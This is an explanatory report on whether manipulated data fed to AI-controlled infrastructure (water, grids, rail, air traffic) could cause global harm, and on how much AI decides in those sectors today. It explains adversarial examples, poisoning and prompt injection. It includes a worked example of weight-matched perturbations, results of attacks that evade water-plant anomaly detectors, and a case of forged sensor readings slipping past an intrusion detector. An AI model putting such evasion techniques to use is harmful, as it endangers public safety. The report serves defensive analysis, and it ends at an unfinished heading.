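# Malicious data fed to AI-controlled infrastructure: could the harm become global, and which systems are most exposed?

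## What it means to feed an AI-controlled system malicious data

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt society, such as electricity, water, transport, health care, finance and communications. For decades, computers have monitored and adjusted the physical equipment in these systems using software that follows rules engineers wrote. Some operators now give part of that work to models that learned their behaviour from data. An AI-controlled system is a physical or operational system in which a learned model makes a decision, or recommends one that people normally follow.

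A learned model gets information about the system it controls only through its inputs. If an attacker falsifies those inputs, the model may make a harmful decision even though its software is intact and nobody has broken into the controller. The possible harm depends first on where the false data enters and how much authority the model has.

### One control loop

An imaginary town stores its drinking water in a tower. A sensor measures the water level, and a cable or radio link carries the reading to a control room, where a database keeps it with years of earlier readings. A learned model combines the level with a forecast of the day's demand and the price of electricity to calculate when the pumps should run. It sends a command to a small industrial computer beside the pumps, which switches them on. The water rises, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

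An attacker can falsify data at several points on this path:

- At the sensor's surroundings. The instrument works properly but measures conditions that someone has disturbed.
- In the sensor itself, for instance in its calibration.
- On the link between the sensor and the control room.
- In the outside feeds. The demand forecast and the electricity price come from other organisations, and the utility may have no way to check them.
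- In the database, if the model learns from old records.
- In the readings that come back after the command, so that the consequences stay hidden.

A control loop tends to correct its own mistakes. If one false reading makes the pumps run too long, the next true reading shows that the water tower is too full, and the pumps stop. An attacker who wants to cause lasting harm therefore usually has to keep sending false readings, each consistent with the one before.

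Many systems also contain more than one learned model, so fooling one of them may achieve nothing. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the attack as a planning problem. They describe the system as a set of states with permitted moves between them. In each state the attacker has some fixed probability of forcing the action they want, and otherwise the system does what it would have done anyway. Their example is a simplified self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. If the car's planner is cautious, one phantom obstacle makes the car slow and then stop. If the designers tuned the planner to keep moving, the car drives around the phantom and the attack fails, even though the vision model made the same mistake in both cases.

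The paper also finds that the best thing to falsify now can depend on which sensor will be easiest to fool two steps later. A utility therefore cannot judge how critical a sensor is by looking only at the model that sensor feeds. The paper is a work in progress that uses a toy model and includes no test on a real vehicle. Still, the principle holds for the water tower, where a false level reading matters only if its effect survives every step between the sensor and the pump.

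### The layers of operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Email, billing and other office computing count as information technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries, sorts this equipment by the Purdue model, a common scheme of stacked levels.

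Level 0 contains the devices that touch the process, here the level sensor and the pumps. Level 1 contains the local controllers that switch the pumps. At level 2, an operator watches a single process on a screen, and at level 3, software supervises the whole site and stores its history. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network. Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which read and write text, in levels 4 and 5. False data can enter at any level. A false reading at level 0 spreads upward to everything that relies on it, while a corrupted record at level 3 may affect only the model trained on it.

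### Whether the AI informs, recommends or acts

CISA's guidance defines AI to include systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which match three degrees of authority quite well. An AI that informs people supplies a forecast or an alarm, and they decide what to do. An AI that recommends a specific action, such as running the second pump from midnight, needs a person to approve it. An AI that acts sends the command itself. CISA urges caution with AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

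These labels can mislead. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds adds little protection. CISA lists overreliance on AI as a risk because staff can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Even a forecast meant only to inform staff in effect controls the pumps if a scheduling program turns it into commands without anyone checking. It is more useful to ask who could still stop the decision, and whether that person has any information that doesn't depend on the falsified data.

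### Four kinds of attack

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, distinguishes between attacks on a running system, attacks on its training data, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in advance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines most of the field's terms more fully, and four of them matter here.

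- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In the classic case, invisible changes to a photograph of a panda led a model to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.
- False data injection means replacing or altering measurements on their way to the system that acts on them. A control centre might receive a figure of 60 megawatts for a power line that really carries 40.
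- Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model or controller is built, so that it later behaves wrongly. Doctored maintenance records, for instance, could teach a model that the vibration of a worn bearing is normal.
- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a language model reads and then follows. A line buried in a supplier's report might lead an AI assistant to record an inspection that never took place.

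The categories overlap. False data injection, a term from control engineering, works just as well against software that contains no AI. If a learned model receives the injected values, though, they can also form an adversarial example. To use a backdoor, an attacker must poison the training data and later supply an input containing the trigger.

The NIST taxonomy also distinguishes attacks by their aim. Integrity attacks make a system give wrong outputs, availability attacks stop people from using it, and privacy attacks extract secrets. When an attacker steers a system's decision, that is an integrity failure, but if the wrong decision shuts down a waterworks, the town soon has an availability problem too.

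### Tailored data

"Personalised malicious data" is not an established technical term, and the NIST glossary has no entry for it. When researchers write about personalisation in attacks, they often mean deceiving people. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) applies the word to fake images, voices and messages that fit one human target. *Gen-AI for User Safety* (2024) describes the best-known case, spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one chosen person instead of sending the same message to thousands. Tailored data is a broader idea that covers false or manipulated input shaped for one model, site or person, whether a human or a machine will read it.

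In the NIST taxonomy, a "targeted" evasion attack is one in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model will give, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, rather than settling for any wrong answer. The data in such an attack need not be tailored to a particular victim.

Some malicious data is tailored to a particular system, while some works against almost any model of a given type. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, single small changes that cause errors when added to most images and that work across neural networks of different designs. Attackers can also rely on transfer, in which an attack built against one model also works on another. They train a substitute model, develop the attack against it, and then try it on the real target.

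An attacker who tailors data to a specific model also needs knowledge of that model or access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. That is a small number for a public website, but a waterworks that keeps its model on an internal network may never allow an outsider any.

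An attacker who tailors data to one site must also account for which sensors the plant has, how their readings move together, and what its staff would find odd. According to CISA, network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for a long time. The guidance also notes that training an AI model often means gathering sensor data from many places into one store, and that an intruder who reaches it can use the data to plan a more precise attack on the physical process.

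Malicious data can be tailored most closely when the target is one person. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026), which concerns AI-enabled physical systems built around individual users, notes that learned methods for detecting manipulated data depend on the individual's characteristics. Attackers could presumably exploit this, because forged readings that would stand out in one patient's record could look ordinary in another's. An attacker who has the patient's history would therefore have an advantage.

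### Why the fit matters

A small calculation shows how much an attacker gains by matching false data to a model. Suppose that a model has 100 inputs and multiplies each by a weight of either +1 or −1, then adds up the results. Suppose also that an attacker can shift every input by 0.1, up or down, and no further. If the shifts are δ₁ to δ₁₀₀ and the weights w₁ to w₁₀₀, the output changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₁₀₀δ₁₀₀.

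If the attacker knows nothing about the weights and picks each direction at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the output typically changes by 0.1 times the square root of 100, which is 1. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each input up where the weight is +1 and down where it is −1. These shifts don't cancel, so the output changes by 0.1 times 100, which is 10.

Suppose the system raises an alarm or opens a valve when the output has moved by 5. Shifts matched to the weights always move the output well past 5, while random shifts of the same size reach it only about once in 3.5 million attempts. A system that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may therefore still fail against an attacker, because noise almost never lines up with the weights.

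Partial knowledge also helps an attacker. Shifting 75 inputs in the right direction and 25 in the wrong one still moves the output by 5 (7.5 minus 2.5). A substitute model can supply this partial knowledge. The advantage of matched shifts over random ones also grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, matched shifts are 100 times as strong, and even a small photograph contains more than 10,000 values.

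Real models are not linear, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but the same idea applies, at least for small changes. An attacker can calculate how a neural network's output would respond to a tiny change in each input, then shift every input in the harmful direction. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in a single step, and it produced the panda image that a model classified as a gibbon.

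Physical limits reduce what an attacker can do, sometimes severely. In the 100-input example, an attacker who can reach only 20 of the inputs can move the output by at most 2. Physical laws may also force two inputs to rise and fall together, as flow readings do at two nearby meters on a pipe. If the model gives those two inputs opposite weights, any changes the attacker makes to them cancel out. If half the inputs form pairs like this, the greatest possible change in the output falls from 10 to 5. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in studies of network security, where attack methods that worked on images produced inputs that could not occur in practice.

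Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, measured both effects on data from two water research facilities, a treatment plant called SWaT and a distribution network called WADI. They attacked neural networks that classify sensor readings as normal or anomalous, comparing a single fixed shift added to every set of readings with shifts calculated separately for each set. They counted an attack as successful only if the neural network gave the wrong answer and the altered readings still respected the relations that hold among the plant's sensors.

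| Type of shift | Treatment plant (SWaT) | Distribution network (WADI) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, method ignores sensor relations | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, method respects sensor relations | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| Fresh for each set of readings, method ignores relations | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| Fresh for each set of readings, method respects relations | 91.2% | 25.6% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the malicious data fit the moment and when it fit the plant, and the strongest attack needed both. Results also differed sharply between the two installations, and the best method failed about three times in four on the distribution data.

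These tests were close to the worst case, because the attacker had full access to the network and could alter the readings directly. The fixed and fresh shifts come from separate experiments with different computing budgets, so they can be compared only roughly. Nishad and colleagues also inferred the sensor relations from past data instead of getting them from the plant's engineers, whose own checks might be stricter. The networks only detected anomalies and didn't control anything. In the fixed-shift tests, the team altered normal readings, so a successful attack caused a false alarm, which is a nuisance and perhaps costly, but much less serious than a burst main.

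Designers have so far only partly managed to train the weakness away. One common defence, showing a model adversarial examples during training, usually makes the model less accurate on honest data. Many published defences have also failed against stronger attacks; Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 of them. The machine-learning methods in wide use have no general proof of security like those that support parts of cryptography.

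### Three dangers that people confuse with this one

An intruder who takes over a controller directly can open a valve without deceiving any model. The NIST taxonomy likewise excludes attacks on the computers that run an AI system, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity. Intruders can also use AI for hacking, for example to find weaknesses in a utility's network, and this threatens even utilities that use no AI. AI also makes mistakes without any attacker. A model may become less accurate because the plant has changed since the model was trained, which engineers call drift.

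The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) similarly distinguishes attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures of design and implementation, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). ClearanceJobs describes the same division in separate DHS guidelines for infrastructure owners, where the last category includes malfunctions from poor planning or execution. Tailored data belongs with the attacks that target AI systems.

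In practice, these categories overlap. An attacker may have to break into a network before they can change the readings on it, and may use AI to calculate the changes. A workable test is whether the model would have made a safe decision if all its data, in training and in operation, had been true. If so, and if its command reached the equipment unaltered, the false data caused the harm.

### What "global concern" can mean

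The phrase has at least three senses, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Harm can be global in three senses. Similar harm can occur in many countries, as when separate attackers strike waterworks in a dozen places over several years, with only local effects each time. A single event can cross borders, such as a disturbance in an electricity grid that several countries share. Or one flaw can cause failures in many places at once, because hundreds of sites run the same supplier's model and the same false input causes errors in all of them. Engineers call this third case a common-cause failure, meaning that many systems fail together because they share a flaw, supplier or input.

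The need to tailor data closely to its target affects each sense of global harm differently. Data that fits one plant may be useless at the next, so harm in many countries would take many separate efforts. An event that crosses borders needs only one success, if the attacker picks a site with the right connections. Simultaneous failure is harder to judge. An attacker who wants to hit many different sites with the same data has to accept a looser fit, and the water experiments suggest that this makes success much less likely. On the treatment data, a fixed shift succeeded roughly half as often as a fresh one, even within a single plant. The drop would probably be larger across plants with different sensors and models. But where many sites run the same model on the same outside feed, one set of false data could fit them all closely.

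## Four views of how serious the danger is

A single false feed could, in principle, mislead hundreds of sites at once. People who work on infrastructure security disagree about how much this matters, and their published arguments fall roughly into four views. These are that the danger could become global, that ordinary intrusion will remain the bigger problem, that AI will fail with no attacker involved, and that operators can manage the danger by limiting what AI may do. Most writers hold more than one of these views. One short statement by Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, supports three of them.

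### The danger could become global

This view combines points from several writers, none of whom makes the full case that tailored data could cause worldwide harm.

The case starts with the authority that operators are giving AI. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee writes that for years operators used machine learning for support work such as weather forecasting, while people kept direct control of critical decisions. Early adopters are now putting AI controllers into the control loop. Lee also reports some early use of AI agents, programs that act on their own, to make decisions at sites such as battery, solar and wind farms. Boards and investors are pushing for adoption, and he thinks operators would move more slowly if the same products weren't called AI. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in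 the warning, but he also sees what his customers install.

Attackers can steer these systems through their inputs. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Easterly expects attackers to manipulate the data and context that autonomous systems receive, so that "the AI, acting exactly as designed, takes harmful actions on its own". They would not need to find a new software flaw.

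*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how false data can cause physical damage. If a pipeline's controller receives falsely low pressure readings, it raises the pressure until the pipe bursts or a safety device activates. The report also describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained one neural network to forge sensor readings and a second to act as the intrusion detector. The forged readings altered the process at two test installations, one for water treatment and one for gas, without setting off an alarm. However, the AI in that experiment was the attacker's tool, and controllers of the kind the report describes follow rules programmed by people. The experiment therefore shows that false data is dangerous, but not that learned models are easier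 to mislead.

For the harm to become global, many sites must also share a weakness. Ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019, according to a market report that Cary and Cebul cite. CISA notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. It warns that closer links between automated actions raise the risk of cascading failure. If a large supplier shipped the same model to utilities in many countries, a single flaw in it could cause failures at many of them (a common-cause failure).

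Operators may also be slow to find such a weakness. Perfettibile reports in *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* that only 9% of energy organisations test their AI with simulated attacks. The figure comes from a forecast report by his employer, Kiteworks, which sells data-security software.

Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that attackers using AI as a weapon could paralyse a country as thoroughly as several nuclear bombs. The most alarming predictions in this debate, like his, often concern threats other than malicious data fed to AI-controlled infrastructure.

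### Ordinary intrusion is the greater danger

An attacker who can already send commands to a pump has little reason to spend months learning how to mislead the model that schedules it. People who hold this view think many attackers have that kind of access or could soon. SANS, which trains security staff, says intruders keep succeeding because of the same structural weaknesses, such as overexposed equipment and poor separation between networks. Lee similarly says that operators who can't handle known threats have no hope against unknown ones.

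Several state-aligned groups also began to map control loops in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which summarises a Dragos review. They identified engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm files to learn how commands produce physical effects. A group with that knowledge can interfere with the process directly. It also has much of what it would need to tailor false data to the site, so the finding partly supports the global view as well.

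Some machine learning researchers have long doubted that adversarial examples matter much outside the laboratory. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues later brought together researchers from industry and universities, and summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". An attacker would use gradients to find the precisely matched shifts described earlier.

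*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains the reasons in more detail for models that detect intruders on computer networks. Real attackers cannot see inside such a model, and its owners don't let outsiders query it. Its inputs also constrain one another, as sensor readings at a water plant do. The paper repeats Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection.

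This argument has two weak points. First, attackers may prefer crude changes that require no knowledge of the model, as the same paper says, but a controller is still dangerous if a crude forgery can mislead it. The argument therefore casts more doubt on the danger from closely tailored data than on the danger from false data in general. Second, victims may fail to recognise these attacks because they blend into normal operations, as Easterly points out.

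A broader objection is that real attackers may have little reason to carry out such attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks on AI, most from a public catalogue, MITRE ATLAS. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics staged the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry it out.

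Cary and Cebul also question whether attackers could do harm on a large scale. Two factories that make the same product for the same company can have very different control systems, so an attack on one may fail at the other. Past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target's systems before they struck. Falsifying one controller's data affects only the equipment it runs, and coordinating many such attacks might be too difficult. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, likewise told Axios that a major attack would hit one industry or a few targets, because attackers would not waste their best tools on everything.

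Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help the most skilled attackers and do little for the rest. That part of the CSET analysis may be out of date, because they wrote it before language models could produce much working code. Axios reports that a Russian-speaking group has since used AI to plan and carry out attacks on more than 600 network security devices. These attacks fit the ordinary-intrusion view well, since the group used AI to do more of what hackers already did.

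CSET returned to the subject in June 2024 with a workshop for US officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors. The workshop report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), concludes that AI in attackers' hands does not necessarily create a new threat, because capable groups already target infrastructure. It describes only limited use of AI in OT, partly because operators feared errors, and no explicit example of generative AI there. If few controllers contain AI, attackers have few models to steer. But Microsoft funded the workshop, and it took place more than a year before Lee described AI entering the control loop.

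### AI will fail without an attacker

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted on 12 February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner analyst Wam Voster says the next great failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than hackers or a natural disaster.

He reasons that modern models are so complex that their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change in settings. Power networks use AI to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. A badly configured model could misclassify ordinary demand as instability, then disconnect part of the grid or cut off customers across a region or several countries.

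The mechanism is plausible, but the announcement does not explain how Gartner chose the date, give a probability or cite past cases from which to estimate a rate. It also does not define a shutdown, so an hour without power in one province and a week without power nationwide would both arguably fulfil the prediction. Gartner directs its clients to a fuller report and sells advice to the security executives the announcement addresses.

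An earlier forecast is another reason for caution. Gartner (2021), in an announcement that also quoted Voster, predicted that attackers would use OT to harm or kill people by 2025. It also predicted that the financial impact of fatal attacks on such systems would exceed $50 billion by 2023, again without giving a method. No fatal attacks on that scale became publicly known, though they would have been hard to miss.

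The case for this view doesn't depend on Gartner's date. Crichton and colleagues point out that nobody can test a new AI product on every input it might receive, so some failures will surprise its operators. CISA warns that AI can raise false alarms, which cause needless shutdowns and distract staff. Lee adds that a supplier might go bankrupt and its product suddenly disappear, and that AI can make it harder to find out why something went wrong. An operator who can't find the cause of a failure may be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

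Accidents and attacks can cause harm in the same way. In Voster's example, the model cuts off customers because it misreads demand. An attacker who falsified the demand figures might produce the same result. An accidental blackout would therefore show how much damage a successful attack could do, but not that anyone could cause a blackout on purpose.

### The danger is manageable

CISA's guidance, the main official source for this view, says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and that operators should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Easterly warned about manipulated data, but she too thinks the problem can be solved by limiting what AI may do, giving it inputs that operators can verify, and keeping people closely involved. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators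 can use.

The strength of this position is that it doesn't require a model that attackers cannot fool. Cary and Cebul give the example of a mechanical pressure-release valve with no network connection, which opens when the real pressure gets too high, whatever the sensors report or the AI decides. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues similarly that, for AI in general, existing measures outside machine learning can often make an attack much less likely to happen or succeed.

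None of these sources says the danger is small, and CISA states that incidents are inevitable. The view depends on conditions that operators may not meet. Lee describes commercial pressure to shorten testing. Crichton and colleagues report that small utilities often lack the staff and money to manage AI risks, and that executives at many organisations haven't settled who is responsible for those risks. They add that existing rules typically require a system either to do something or not to do it, which fits poorly with a model's probabilistic behaviour.

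Deciding what counts as a safety decision is also difficult. In the imaginary town described earlier, choosing when to run the pumps looks like a matter of saving electricity, but it endangers lives if a false reading leaves the water tower empty when a fire breaks out.

### Five questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and each view depends on different answers.

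| Question | The danger could become global | Ordinary intrusion is the greater danger | AI will fail without an attacker | The danger is manageable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI decide? | Yes, in systems that many people depend on | Either answer, though "rarely" helps | Yes | Not on matters of safety |
| Can tailored data change its decisions? | Yes, under real operating conditions | Either answer | Either answer | Either answer |
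| Does a changed decision cause physical harm? | Yes, despite the protections in place | Either answer | Yes, or at least a loss of service | Rarely, because something independent stops it |
| Would attackers choose this method? | Yes, at least some capable ones | No, while easier methods work | Either answer | Either answer |
| Can the harm spread between countries? | Yes | Either answer | Either answer, since Gartner predicts a shutdown in one country | No, or operators can contain it |

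The global view is the most demanding because it is right only if the answer to all five questions is yes. If someone thought each yes was 80% likely and treated the questions as independent, the chance of five yeses would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The questions are not independent, since attackers are more likely to choose a method that works, and that would probably raise the figure. If only the last answer were no, individual countries would still face a serious danger.

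Several of the views can also be true together. A country could suffer most of its harm from ordinary intrusion and also have a blackout that an AI causes by accident. The views conflict most over whether protections stop a wrong decision and over which method attackers would choose. The first question divides the global view from the manageable one. The answer to the second may change over time, because tailored data will become more attractive by comparison if utilities fix the weaknesses that make direct intrusion easy.

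## Where AI makes or shapes decisions in infrastructure today

How much AI decides on its own varies widely between sectors, and often within a single control room. On the electricity grid, learned models mostly forecast and advise, and only a few documented ones operate equipment directly. Driverless taxis and card-payment systems act all day without human approval.

The table sorts the main uses by how much authority the AI has. "In use" means that at least one operator relies on the AI in daily work, not that the practice is common.

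| Sector and use | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity: forecasting demand and battery charge | Informs | In use |
| Electricity: predicting equipment failures | Informs | In use |
| Electricity: making sense of outage reports | Informs | On trial |
| Electricity: rerouting power around a congested line | Recommends | In use in at least one control room |
| Electricity: rerouting power on local networks | Reportedly acts | In use at one utility or more |
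| Electricity: running batteries and flexible demand | Acts | On sale, extent of use unclear |
| Electricity: changing protection settings in real time | Acts | Mostly researched |
| Railways: rerouting trains with learned models | Recommends | Mostly researched |
| Air traffic: planning flights and staffing days ahead | Recommends | Mostly researched |
| Data-centre cooling | Acts | In use |
| Driverless taxis | Acts | In use |
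| Hospitals: reading medical images | Mostly informs | In use |
| Finance: blocking suspicious card payments | Acts | In use |
| Traffic signals: suggesting new timings | Recommends | In use in some cities |
| Telecoms: answering network engineers' questions | Informs | In use at one power company or more |
| Water treatment | Unclear | Unclear |

### Which models work at which level

CISA's December 2025 guidance lists example uses of AI for each level of the Purdue model. At level 0, sensors and other field devices mainly supply data. At level 1, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. CISA places no AI models below level 1, so these are the closest to the moving equipment.

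Models at level 2 monitor data from a single process and alert operators to early signs of a fault. At level 3, models use a whole site's records to predict when machines will need maintenance and to give operators recommendations. At levels 4 and 5, the business network, language models and AI agents streamline office work, while other AI compares plant data with office data to find threats.

The two kinds of model suit different jobs. A predictive model takes in numbers and returns a number or a category, and a small one can run on the controller itself. A language model needs far more computing power, and its designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Both traits make language models hard to use in equipment that must respond on time and in the same way every time.

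Predictive models near the equipment mostly take measurements and language models in the office mostly take text, so an attacker would need different false data for each. CISA advises operators to push data out of the plant network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. With that setup, a language model fed false text could give office staff bad information but could not move a valve.

CISA's list includes both established and potential uses of AI and doesn't mark which are which, so anyone who wants to know where AI is already in use has to look at particular operators.

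### Forecasts on the electricity grid

In 2024, grid operators mostly wrote about AI as something to explore. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". In its *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), ISON, a network of grid operators, described automated decision support as a subject of early research. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The American Public Power Association's summary describes a rush of new products arriving as the grid was becoming more complicated.

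*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, sorts uses of AI into four groups: detecting faults, predicting, controlling, and business tasks such as answering customers. Prediction is the most familiar, because utilities were forecasting demand long before they used machine learning.

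The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand and serves more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that its staff use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, individually and in total. The other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption at short notice. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

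Each tool averages the results of seven kinds of model, and ERCOT adds an eighth for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but it protects less against a false input that all seven receive, because they may all err in the same direction.

ERCOT describes these tools as a way for staff to find and analyse problems in the electricity market, and mentions no automatic link from the forecasts to power stations or batteries. But it warns that data may need better protection once a new model uses it for critical decisions, even if nobody considered it sensitive before. A weather feed or a battery's reported charge could then become a target.

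ERCOT, a large and closely watched grid operator, also has evidence that bad data can affect decisions on the grid without any AI. It uses a conventional optimisation program to set prices and how much each power station should generate. When ERCOT's staff investigated strange prices, they traced most of them to errors in the program's input data. Some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT does not suggest that the errors were deliberate, and their known effect was on prices rather than equipment.

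### Advice in the control room

Operators who receive only a forecast must work out what to do themselves. Some newer tools also suggest an action. The best-documented is GridOptions, which a European transmission operator uses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in such an operator's control room.

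GridOptions deals with congestion, where a power line is carrying, or will soon carry, more power than it safely can. If the line shuts down, its power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them too, and a chain of such failures can cause a large blackout. Operators can often prevent this by opening and closing switches to reroute the power. The number of possible switch combinations is enormous, and operators have traditionally relied on experience and simulations to find a good one.

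The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and produces several different plans. It shows the advantages and disadvantages of each, including how complicated it would be to carry out. The AI cannot act itself, so an operator picks a plan, or none, and does the switching.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote their framework for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. They distinguish three ways of sharing control:

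- In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers information and may suggest actions, but only people carry them out.
- In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act. They must keep telling each other what they are doing.
- In full AI-based control, the AI carries out simple functions by itself while a person directs the overall task. If something fails, people must be able to take back control in fine detail.

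GridOptions offers only the first of these. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it shown to work there before anyone tries the others, and they say that AI decision support in such control rooms is "still in its infancy". They also report that the tool still lacks measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability, so its operators can't say how well it would cope with false measurements. One of these researchers also led the main paper on GridOptions, so the account comes from people close to the project, though they are frank about what is missing.

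Language models are also moving towards the control room, although CISA places them mostly in the business network. California's main grid operator is testing an assistant called Genie, according to Stewart and colleagues. Its staff normally read large numbers of outage reports, many in free text, to judge how each outage will affect the grid. Genie picks out the important terms, links them to live system data and the weather, and explains the situation in ordinary language. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presented a similar tool for control-room alarms that runs a model on local computers. ERCOT sees a possible future role for language models in emergencies, when they might recommend cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

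Although none of these tools operates a switch, they bring text into control rooms where most of the data used to be numerical. An attacker who could write or alter an outage report might influence what an operator believes about the state of the grid without tampering with any sensors.

### Where software acts on the grid

Stewart and colleagues write that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control, but they give one example of an AI system that takes action itself, at Entergy Louisiana. The system uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them in time. It also reportedly reroutes power and isolates faults automatically, and has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost supply.

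This is only limited evidence of AI control. The figures come from a trade article, and Stewart and colleagues do not explain how anyone counted the avoided outages. Utilities have also rerouted power automatically for years with software that follows fixed rules, so the learned model may be choosing how to reroute power, or it may only be predicting failures while older software does the switching. An attacker who falsified meter data could directly cause an outage if the model controls the switching, but might only send out a repair crew unnecessarily if it just predicts failures.

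The case for letting software act without human approval is stronger when it coordinates batteries, solar panels and flexible demand, because nobody can approve every command to hundreds of batteries that may each need a new instruction within minutes. Stewart and colleagues list products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that use AI for this work, and others that learn customers' habits to control their appliances when demand is high. These products fit Lee's account of AI agents making decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. The list doesn't show how many sites have switched the function on, or how much of the decision the software's learned part makes.

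To prevent fires, utilities in dry regions place sensors and cameras near power lines and use machine-learning models to detect smoke or dangerous conditions. Stewart and colleagues note that a warning can lead the system to cut power to the line. False data indicating a fire could therefore black out the customers on that line, while hiding a real fire could be much worse.

AI with more authority over infrastructure still exists mainly in research. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to control batteries and switch power lines in simulations. Others train neural networks to imitate the slow calculations that find the cheapest safe way to run a grid. In some of their designs, a second program based on the laws of physics checks the network's proposal before it is carried out. Stewart and colleagues name only one product that uses AI to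 change a grid's protection settings in real time, and the only source they cite for it is its developer's website.

### Railways and air traffic

Railways already use a lot of automation, but most of it is not AI in the sense used here. The control system of the Swiss Federal Railways follows trains in real time and suggests new routes to dispatchers when something goes wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that such systems have traditionally relied on operations research, which uses mathematical methods that people program. False train positions could mislead these systems as well as AI.

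Learned models are at an earlier stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a dispatching assistant at the German national railway among efforts to improve rerouting, but do not say how much of the network it covers or how often dispatchers follow its advice. Much of the other work uses Flatland, a simulated railway where researchers train many AI agents, each responsible for one train.

Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Their attention is the main limit on how many aircraft can use a piece of airspace, which gives the industry a strong reason to automate. Much of the research on automation concerns planning up to seven days before the flights. At that stage, software can propose different routes or move controllers to busier areas, and people have plenty of time to check the result. A false traffic forecast might cause delays or leave a shift understaffed,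 but controllers on the day would still see where the aircraft were.

### Data centres, cars, hospitals and other sectors

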